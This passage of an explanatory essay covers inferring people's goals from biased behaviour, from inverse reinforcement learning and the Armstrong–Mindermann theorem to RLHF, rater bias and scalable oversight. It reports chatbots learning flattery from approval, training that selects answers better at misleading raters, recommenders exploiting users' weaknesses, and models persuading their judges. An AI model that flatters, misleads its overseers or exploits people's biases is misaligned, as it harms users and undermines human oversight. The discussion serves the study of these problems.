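The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". β measures how reliably a person picks the better option, and is different from the β of present bias. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. If the gym is worth 1 unit more to Ruth than the sofa, she goes 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The formula comes from economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice to the version of inverse reinforcement learning that became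 standard after 2008.

Even when the formula is exactly right, behaviour doesn't completely determine the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every option. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that adding a term that depends on the person's situation can also leave them unchanged. These ambiguities do little harm as long as her surroundings stay the same, because the same actions are best under every version of the rewards.

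### Why random noise cannot represent a bias

Ruth stayed at home for nine of her twelve planned sessions. Under the exponential formula, the option with the higher reward always has the higher probability, whatever positive value β takes. Noise can bring the better option's share down towards half, but never below it. The rewards that best fit Ruth's record satisfy:

β × (reward of gym − reward of sofa) = ln(3/9) = −1.10

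The algorithm therefore infers that Ruth prefers the sofa. With only twelve evenings, this could still be chance, since a fair coin lands heads three times or fewer in twelve tosses about 7% of the time. But if she went on 30 evenings out of 120, the probability of so few by chance would be less than one in a million. More data would increase the probability that the algorithm assigns to her preferring the sofa, even if she values exercise and has a strong present bias. The formula assumes that her errors are random, but present bias pushes her consistently towards the sofa.

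Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last one. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing. After Alice had relaxed for six days, an algorithm that allowed only for random noise in her choices gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because under the algorithm's assumptions only a great deal of noise could explain the whole sequence. A second algorithm, which allowed for Alice giving too much weight to the present, never gave a high probability that she did not care.

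False beliefs cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she likes walking. Goals are even harder to infer from long plans. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. An algorithm that assumes she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of those days, and could easily do better than one that identifies her real goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong.

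Researchers can make β vary with circumstances, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does for biased raters who help train AI systems, but someone first has to decide which choices to trust less.

### The easy goal inference problem

Even unlimited data might not be enough to work out what a person wants. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined researchers with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Ruth's table would cover every evening she could ever have, and everything she would say to anyone who asked about them. The researchers would only have to extract a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano thought nobody knew how to do this, even for a simple imaginary person in a toy world.

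Machine learning usually progresses by making predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts Ruth's choices perfectly. A system that followed it would do exactly what she would do, including staying on the sofa on Tuesdays and avoiding running. To serve her better than she does herself, it would need information about which choices are mistakes, which the table doesn't contain. This is why Christiano calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair".

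A crude model of human error can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, because drivers going from one place to another mostly know what they want and how to get it. Christiano doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that brain science would solve the problem. If researchers found a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thought it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is different from a person's own goals.

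### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her errors. Her *policy* π is what she does in each situation:

p(R) = π

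An observer can see only π, and has to work out both p and R from it.

**Theorem.** For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

**Proof.** Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof is trivial. They add that any planner that can produce the behaviour will do so for some reward function. Ruth's behaviour therefore rules out no goal and very few kinds of irrationality.

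Take her Tuesday evening, and let staying at home be worth 0. In the earlier example a session cost 10 units of effort and brought 15 units of later benefit. At least three explanations fit:

| Ruth is... | What going is worth to her | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and indifferent to health | −10, all effort and no benefit | She takes the best option | Leaving her alone |
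| Anti-rational, with the reverse reward | +10 | She takes the worst option | Getting her to the gym, and undoing most of what she does |
| Biased | −10 + 15 = +5 | She counts the later benefit at 0.6 of its value, so going seems to be worth −1 | Helping her keep to her plan |

Further observation doesn't decide between them. If Ruth packs her gym bag on Monday, she could be a rational person who likes packing bags or an anti-rational one who hates it. If she looks both ways before crossing the road, the anti-rational Ruth wants to be run over and is acting against that goal. Almost everyone would find this explanation absurd, but nothing in her behaviour rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

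They also ask how much harm an AI could do if it acted on the wrong reward function. The *regret* of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best available policy:

regret = value of the best policy − value of the policy followed

They apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

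A small example shows where the half comes from. An AI has to book Ruth either a gym session or an evening at home, and knows only that each is worth between −1 and +1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if it books an option worth −1 when the other was worth +1. Suppose it books the gym with probability q. If the gym is worth −1 and home is worth +1, its average regret is 2q. If the values are reversed, its average regret is 2(1 − q). These add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. Tossing a coin makes both equal to 1, so the lowest achievable worst-case average regret is 1, half the maximum.

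This is a worst case that counts every reward function as possible, including the wish to be run over. It shows that an AI with no assumptions about how rational Ruth is cannot protect her by being cautious, but it doesn't predict how badly a real system would do.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Anti-rational Ruth looks like just the sort of theory that this habit ought to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it, which is a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. Their argument runs as follows:

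1. Any planner and reward function that fit Ruth's behaviour can be used to generate it. Together they therefore take about as long to describe as the behaviour does, or longer.
2. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than the behaviour itself. Perhaps Ruth wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless. Perhaps she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else, and always takes the highest reward on offer. Or perhaps she gets −1 for whatever she does and always takes the lowest.
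3. So these absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible explanation has to include more information, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language, although one could invent a strange language in which the sensible explanation was very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fourth step without proving it. They point to the *anchoring bias*, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one experiment the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person's errors would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied gambles like the ones that caught out Leonard Savage, participants differed over which answer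 was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Even if the fourth step is wrong, we cannot use simplicity to tell Ruth's goals from their exact opposite. If we reverse the reward function in the true explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues whatever scores lowest, the new explanation is only about two minus signs longer and predicts the same behaviour.

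Finding the simplest account of what a person does still leaves open which part of it describes what she wants. Ruth's goals help to cause her behaviour, so the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour probably represents those goals somewhere. But nothing in the program would be labelled "goal", and one could call the entire program her planner and say that she wants nothing.

### Attempts to model people's mistakes

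Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by making assumptions about how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), two years before the theorem appeared. They simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice, whom economists would call naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but she passes a donut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Beth, whom they would call sophisticated, has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

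The algorithm calculated the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, present bias and noise, given the route. In one test, the data showed the same person eating donuts twice and reaching the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that left out present bias inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise.

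Evans and colleagues could not look up the right answer, so they asked 50 people to judge the same three walks. Of these, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is hard to distinguish from an even split, though Evans and colleagues describe it as a majority agreeing with the algorithm. Other participants saw Beth's detour on a route with a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. They were not told what she knew, and they explained the detour more often by a false belief or a simple preference than by temptation. The detour is good evidence of self-control only to someone who already knows that Beth had the facts right.

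The restaurant algorithm tested for biases that its designers had listed in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to train a neural network to learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids to collect rewards: rational, short-sighted, naive about their present bias, sophisticated about it, overconfident and underconfident, each with and without random noise.

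Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumption. One method learned the planner from 7,000 tasks in which the demonstrator's goal was known, then inferred the goal in 1,000 others. Another started with a rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. They scored each method by how much of the available reward could be collected by acting on its inferred goals. They also tested how often it predicted the demonstrator's next move after the walls were rearranged.

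| Method | Reward, average of all demonstrators | Reward, naive demonstrator | Moves predicted, naive demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn it, starting from rationality | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn it from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

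Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The method with no assumption about rationality (last row) predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing about the goal, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

The gains from learning a planner were also smaller than the losses from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the network recovered about 87%. All the methods that learned a planner assumed that people make the same kinds of mistake in every task. Shah and colleagues accept that this is a strong assumption. It may not hold for Ruth, who is a poor judge of exercise but may be an excellent judge of books.

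### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrational behaviour can often reveal more about a person's goal than perfectly rational behaviour. They tested eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in simulations of small random worlds. For seven of the eight, at some strength, an observer learned more about the goal than from rational behaviour, provided that the observer had the correct model of the irrationality.

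Ruth's example shows why. Suppose an observer wants to know whether she values the benefit of a session at 15 units or 30. A rational Ruth would go in both cases, since each is more than the 10 units of effort, so the observer couldn't tell from her attendance which value is right. But if she has a present bias of 0.6, she stays at home when the benefit is 15, as before, and goes when it is 30, because −10 + 18 = +8. An observer who knows about her bias can tell the two cases apart by seeing whether she goes.

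Chan and colleagues found the same thing in a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned far ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching her revealed almost nothing about her preferences. A short-sighted driver drove off the edge of the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged politely. Her behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify her preferences with certainty.

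The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Someone who assumed Ruth was rational would conclude from her evening at home that the benefit was worth less than 10 units to her. In the simulations, treating a biased person's errors as random was sometimes worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. Observers who identified the right type of bias often did well, even if they misjudged its strength.

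All of this took place in simulation because, as Chan and colleagues explain, researchers can't check an inference about real people without knowing what those people really wanted. They could find that out only by making assumptions about the people's behaviour or answers.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake about the goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that it can cause a large one. For any set of observed actions in a task where actions can vary continuously, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose goal is very far from the one the model infers. This person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions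 only at the exact actions the observer recorded.

Real people are not out to fool an algorithm in this way. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition on how behaviour depends on the goal. Roughly, if wanting something more makes an action less likely, wanting it more still must not make that action likely again. Under this condition they proved that:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour

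The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the goal. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the goal.

Researchers tested how the accuracy of a model of human behaviour affects estimates of people's goals, using simulated grids and a computer game about landing a spacecraft. They also used recordings of ten people playing the game. These players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. As the model came closer to how they played, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

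This is encouraging, but the only thing to infer in the game was the position of a landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the correct model would identify a unique goal, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Some ordinary biases could also violate their condition. For example, a woman who doesn't care about her health stays at home, and one who cares a little goes running, but one who cares enormously and remembers a neighbour who died may also stay at home.

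*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves a more pessimistic result. For a very wide class of models, an accurate inference cannot be guaranteed if the observed behaviour departs even slightly from the model's assumptions. The results are compatible, because a method can work in most cases without being guaranteed to. Working in most cases may be good enough for recommending films, but it is less reassuring for a system that makes large decisions on someone's behalf and is rarely corrected.

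### What work since 2025 has added

Recent research has mostly made it clearer which kinds of evidence can help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from how each one turns out. An observer sees only her choices. Suppose a yoga class is good 60% of the time, but Ruth recognises only 80% of the good sessions and mistakes 10% of the bad ones for good. She will experience the class as good this often:

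0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52

She will then make each choice with the same probability as an unbiased person whose class really is good 52% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the two people's choices can never tell which one is biased.

Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the person already believes. If the observer deliberately spoils a run of sessions, an unbiased Ruth will lose interest in the class, while a Ruth with strong confirmation bias will explain the bad sessions away and keep going. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run can distinguish the two almost perfectly, if the biased person starts out confident enough. The same test can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the yoga example. Ruth would also probably not agree to let her phone spoil her classes in order to study her, although the paper includes a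 gentler version that leaves her free to choose her classes.

Preferences are also hard to infer when people are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. The first makes fewer serious mistakes over time, until on average they hardly matter. An observer can tell which option is best for this learner, but no method is guaranteed to reveal how the others compare. If Ruth tries several sports and ends up always swimming, she may like yoga nearly as much or not at all. The second kind keeps choosing according to the exponential formula. If Ruth eventually swims 60% of the time, does yoga 30% and runs 10%, then with β = 1 she values swimming 0.69 units above yoga, and yoga 1.10 units above running. An observer can work out these differences because she doesn't always choose the same sport,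 provided that her choices follow the formula the observer assumes.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if an expert is slightly wrong about the aim of a task, the error carries over into the inferred reward function, and no number of demonstrations removes it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that if two possible worlds would produce the same personal archive but call for different actions, any method that relies on the archive alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The paper adds that reliable statements of the person's preferences, interventions, or a good reason to rule out one world could distinguish the two.

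### Where the missing assumptions might come from

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that people's goals are unknowable. People work out one another's goals every day, and often agree. Ruth's sister and her doctor would probably both say that she wants to be healthy and finds it hard to get off the sofa. The theorem applies to human observers too, so both must be relying on more than her behaviour, namely shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*.

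Many of these assumptions are too obvious for anyone to mention. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that being angry is unpleasant. Others are rules for settling conflicts, such as that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes. When programmers correct what look like obvious errors in the data, they often build in such assumptions without noticing. Resource rationality might supply more by suggesting which mistakes a mind with limited time would make, though Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice.

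Nobody could write out the full list by hand, but an AI system could learn many of these assumptions from people's judgements about one another. This seems the most promising reply to the theorem, but agreement between observers doesn't show that they are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even when observers agree, as everyone who meets Ruth at sixty-seven may agree that she has no interest in exercise, they can all fail to realise that her goal had drifted.

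Another response is to ask the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot that has learned the wrong reward function seeks targeted explanations from people. The method treats a person's first demonstrations and her later, targeted ones as reliable about different features of the task, since she may have paid attention to different things each time.

An answer is also behaviour. Christiano's table already includes everything Ruth would say, and some planner would make her say "I want to be healthy" whatever she wanted. Asking helps only if one assumes that sincere answers are usually a fair guide to people's goals. But most people already accept that assumption, and it is much more modest than a complete theory of human error. It also lets an observer choose between the explanations of Ruth's Tuesday evening. If she says that she wants to go and is annoyed the next morning,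 she is far more likely to be biased than indifferent.

Her answer is less useful when she has no settled goal to report, like the cafeteria customer who took whichever dessert was in front. It can also be wrong in the same way as her behaviour. If someone asked whether she wanted to take up running, she would say no, because she believes it might kill her. To learn that she would want to run if she knew the real risks, they would also have to ask for her reasons, then decide that her belief about the risks is a mistake but her wish to stay alive is not.

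### Knowing someone's biases makes her easier to exploit

The research described so far treats a good model of a person's mistakes as a way of helping her. Gorman and Armstrong warn that it is also a way of taking advantage of her. They simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000, and whose only aim is to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to what the user enjoys, such as its genre and story, and five that work on her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that she finishes it is:

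exp(−(mismatch with her preferences)² − (mismatch with her weaknesses)²)

She gains only from videos that match her preferences. A video that matches them poorly has negative value to her, because she would have been better off doing something else.

Across 150 simulated users, a system that had information about both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When another system always recommended the video the user would most enjoy, users finished only about 46% of the videos, but the average value to them was about +3. A system that started with information about only the users' preferences did them the least harm at first, then became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. One that started with information about only their weaknesses began by exploiting those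 weaknesses as fully as it could.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, and that AI should learn values directly instead of deducing them from behaviour and a model of bias. Their simulation gives this general claim limited support, because they stipulated that cliffhangers raise viewing but add nothing to enjoyment. Still, real businesses can profit from knowing people's irrationalities. A gym can sell monthly contracts to people who overestimate how often they will go, without knowing whether any of them wants to be healthy.

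Withholding information about Ruth's biases from an AI would also make it less useful to her. A system given only the information that she values her health might schedule an exercise session every Tuesday without ever identifying why she keeps missing it. To help, it would need to take into account that her resolve fails at seven in the evening, but the same information could be used to sell her a film when she is most likely to buy one.

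## How human bias affects the training and checking of AI

Developers of chatbots usually show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on the replies, rather than inferring people's goals from their behaviour. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People can compare two answers about exercise without getting off the sofa, which is what Ruth fails to do on Tuesdays, but their judgement can still be biased. Someone who, like Ruth, knew a marathon runner who died at fifty-eight may underrate an answer that recommends exercise.

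### From comparisons to a training signal

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that running is too dangerous at her age and asks for something gentler. RLHF turns people's opinions of the possible replies into a change in the chatbot's behaviour:

1. The chatbot, which has already learned to write from a large body of text, produces two answers. One praises Ruth's caution and suggests strolling. The other explains that few people die while running and suggests how a beginner can start.
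2. Raters read both answers and choose the one they prefer.
3. A second program, called a *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score, so that differences in score predict which answers raters choose.
4. Developers adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, with a limit on how far it can move from its original behaviour.

The third step usually assumes the same exponential choice formula as inverse reinforcement learning. With two answers, it gives:

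difference in score = ln(share of raters who prefer the first / share who prefer the second)

If 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that praises Ruth's caution, it scores ln(60/40) = 0.41 more than the correction. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what an ideal version of the fourth step would do with these scores:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(s × score)

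Here s measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot praised Ruth's caution 30% of the time before this training:

| Strength of training (s) | How often the chatbot praises Ruth's caution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters were split 60 to 40, but after strong training the chatbot gives the majority's preferred answer almost every time. This happens because the developers train it to maximise a score, not to reproduce the raters' split.

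### Random and shared errors

Raters also make random mistakes, for example when they are tired or misread a line. If 80% of attentive raters would choose the correction, but a third of all raters are inattentive and choose at random, the correction's share falls to 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 50% = 70%, and its lead in score falls from 1.39 to 0.85. Because the correction still leads, training moves the chatbot in the right direction. As more raters take part, their random mistakes cancel out and the reward model estimates the lead more accurately.

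As with Ruth's attendance record, more data doesn't correct an error that is consistently in one direction. If 60% of raters prefer the praise because they too think running is dangerous, asking 10,000 people instead of 100 will only show that the share who prefer it is very probably between 59% and 61%.

### Giving biased choices less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues try to correct for errors that raters share by reducing the influence of choices that look biased. They used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal 29 biases. Each question had one sound answer and one biased answer. They then simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times as often as the sound one, and trained a small language model on these choices.

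A second AI system acted as a judge and estimated the probability, D, that each choice reflected a bias. The estimate determined how much the choice counted:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

A choice with a 20% probability of bias has a weight of 0.998, one with 40% has a weight of 0.5, and one with 60% has a weight of 0.002. The reward model multiplies the difference in score by this weight when it predicts the choice, so it learns almost nothing from a choice with a weight near zero.

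The judge assesses the rater's choice as well as the question. A rater who answers the Linda problem correctly has shown good judgement on a question most people get wrong, and ignoring every answer to that problem would waste that judgement. In a smaller test, a version that assessed only the question did no better than ordinary training.

Horter and colleagues measured how often each trained model gave the sound answer:

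| Biased choices for each sound one | Ordinary training | With reduced weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. When sound and biased choices were equal in number, ordinary training barely changed this rate, because the choices favoured neither answer. When the simulated raters were wrong three-quarters of the time, ordinary training left the model hardly ever right. With reduced weights, training on the same data made the model more accurate than it had been before training.

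The result is impressive, but real training would be harder. The experimenters constructed the biased choices, and every question had a known right answer. They also used 20 questions with known answers per bias to find out for which biases the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those. Most importantly, the method worked only where the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that it identified more than 85% of the time, reduced weights raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four where it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one percentage point. A judge that has learned from human writing may share some of the raters' biases, and could then miss the errors that most need correcting.

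Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and say they do so only where long-running experiments show that people choose less rationally. But psychologists still disagree about some of those experiments. One of the two sets of questions treats the sunk cost effect as an error, although a reluctance to waste $600 might be what gets Ruth to the gym. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers have to choose which biases a model should keep, and suggests judging each by how well it works in the world. Judging biases this way is close to Gigerenzer's ecological rationality, and requires knowing what the user is trying to achieve.

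### How approval teaches flattery

A chatbot that praises Ruth's mistaken caution shows *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found this tendency in several commercial assistants. They also found, in existing records of human preferences, that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues add that this was true even after Sharma's team accounted for how truthful the answers were.

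Raters may prefer flattering answers for at least two reasons. A rater may prefer an answer because it seems kinder to the user, even if she knows that the user is wrong. Or she may share the user's mistake and prefer the answer that agrees with her. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, flattery should be worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. This is worth testing because, if it is true, developers might reduce flattery by having other people rate the answers, though that wouldn't help with a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

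The same paper tested how often reward models give higher scores to flattery. The researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

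They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing among more answers made flattery more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less common on the rest. Rewarding approval favoured the truth most of the time in this test.

Counting how many comparisons flattery wins is not enough to predict the result, because the size of each majority matters too. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so dangerous that 95% prefer the correction. The average difference in score is:

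0.9 × ln(55/45) − 0.1 × ln(95/5) = 0.18 − 0.29 = −0.11

Corrections score higher on average than flattery, although they usually lose to it. But this average predicts only the effect of gentle training. When developers train harder for high scores, the highest scores matter most, and a few exceptionally pleasing flattering answers can win even if flattery scores worse on average. Ruth had the same problem when she chose the top-rated exercise programme from a long list.

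Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In Ruth's example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference for praise, and the chatbot would keep praising her caution 30% of the time however much the developers trained it. Such a penalty is the smallest change that stops training from making flattery worse, but it doesn't reduce the flattery that was already there. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell that Ruth is mistaken and that an answer agrees with her. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer only implies it, for example by listing gentle walks without mentioning running.

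Training can also reward errors that raters don't notice. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on an AI safety forum, describes how this could get worse over time. Raters mark down the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss, so repeated training selects for answers that are better at misleading them. One participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model would cause a disaster. The other agrees that small errors everywhere would be tolerable, but argues that in some situations human ratings are very far from what people want, and that training pushes the system towards those situations.

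### Biases in the models' own advice

Flattery depends on what the user believes, but models also show biases when the user has expressed no opinion. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how a range of models and 285 people chosen to represent the US population responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. Other dilemmas were about whether to break a moral rule for a better outcome.

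In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people did, meaning a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result. In a second study, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that every model they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" would mean in practice. People did not show this bias. Such a model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, and also when she asks whether to keep quiet about it.

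Omission bias may not be an error, since many people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A model that favours inaction may have learned a moral view rather than a mistake. The preference for "no" is easier to criticise, because giving the nurse contradictory advice is wrong on any moral view.

These findings also don't show that raters caused the biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* attributes such biases partly to the human writing that models first learn from. RLHF and other later training may then strengthen them or add new ones. Raters are unlikely to have directly passed on a bias towards "no" that people don't have, but they might have rewarded cautious answers so consistently that the model learned to say "no" too often.

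*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier work on models' moral judgements and found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. It concluded that some published comparisons between models and people did not hold up. A bias towards "no" is one example of this sensitivity to wording, which makes it risky to infer a stable moral outlook from one set of questions.

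### When people check the answers

Raters can compare two answers about exercise fairly easily, but they find it much harder to check work they couldn't have done themselves. Researchers call the search for ways to check such work *scalable oversight*. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

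In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from that study. On questions of factual knowledge, people were most accurate when they did not consult the model, and longer conversations were associated with worse results. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

A person who defers to a model whenever she doesn't know the answer can score well without any real checking. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. Working alone and guessing the rest, she would score 30% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. If she defers to the model on the rest, she scores 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%. She beats the model, but she has caught none of its errors on the questions she couldn't answer herself. As models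 improve, a larger share of their errors will be on questions that people can't answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, using questions too hard for most of them. The model alone got 75% right, and people who could question it as they liked got 69%. Another group, who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's own score. On average, involving a person did not make the answers more accurate, and in the first group it made them less accurate.

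The main experiment gave people more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

1. estimated the probability that each of two answers was correct
2. read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time"
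3. revised their estimate
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI
5. gave a final estimate

Half of the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The suggestions made no significant difference overall. Participants got 73% right with them and 74% without. GPT-4 itself got 75%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave.

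Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But someone who weighs evidence properly should, on average, become less confident in false claims as she looks into them. One participant wrote after researching a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others who found no contradiction treated that as confirmation, although they might have missed one because they didn't understand the subject.

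Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. That seems likely, but GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and those may be the ones on which easily found sources are misleading. If so, an impartial researcher might have been misled too. Experts also thought that only 39% of the suggestions for the twelve wrong answers would steer a non-expert in the right direction.

The authors tested two simple forms of help on questions with two possible answers, and they say this reveals little about scalable oversight in general. They did not test longer debates between AI systems. They also note that confirmation bias might be weaker in experts, or matter less when answers are easier to check. The models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. Deferring to them may therefore be more accurate, but people also have less reason to look for the mistakes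 that remain.

People's judgement of an answer can also depend on who they believe wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often could not tell whether a person or a language model had written a moral justification. They agreed more with the justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of who had actually written them. Hiding the source from raters would prevent this, but many checking jobs require raters to know they are checking an AI.

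### Can the AI persuade its judge?

The AI system in these experiments only produced an answer, and the person's own habits shaped how they judged it. A system might also argue well enough to change the judge's mind. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A judge should change her mind when she hears good reasons, but she may not be able to tell them from false ones.

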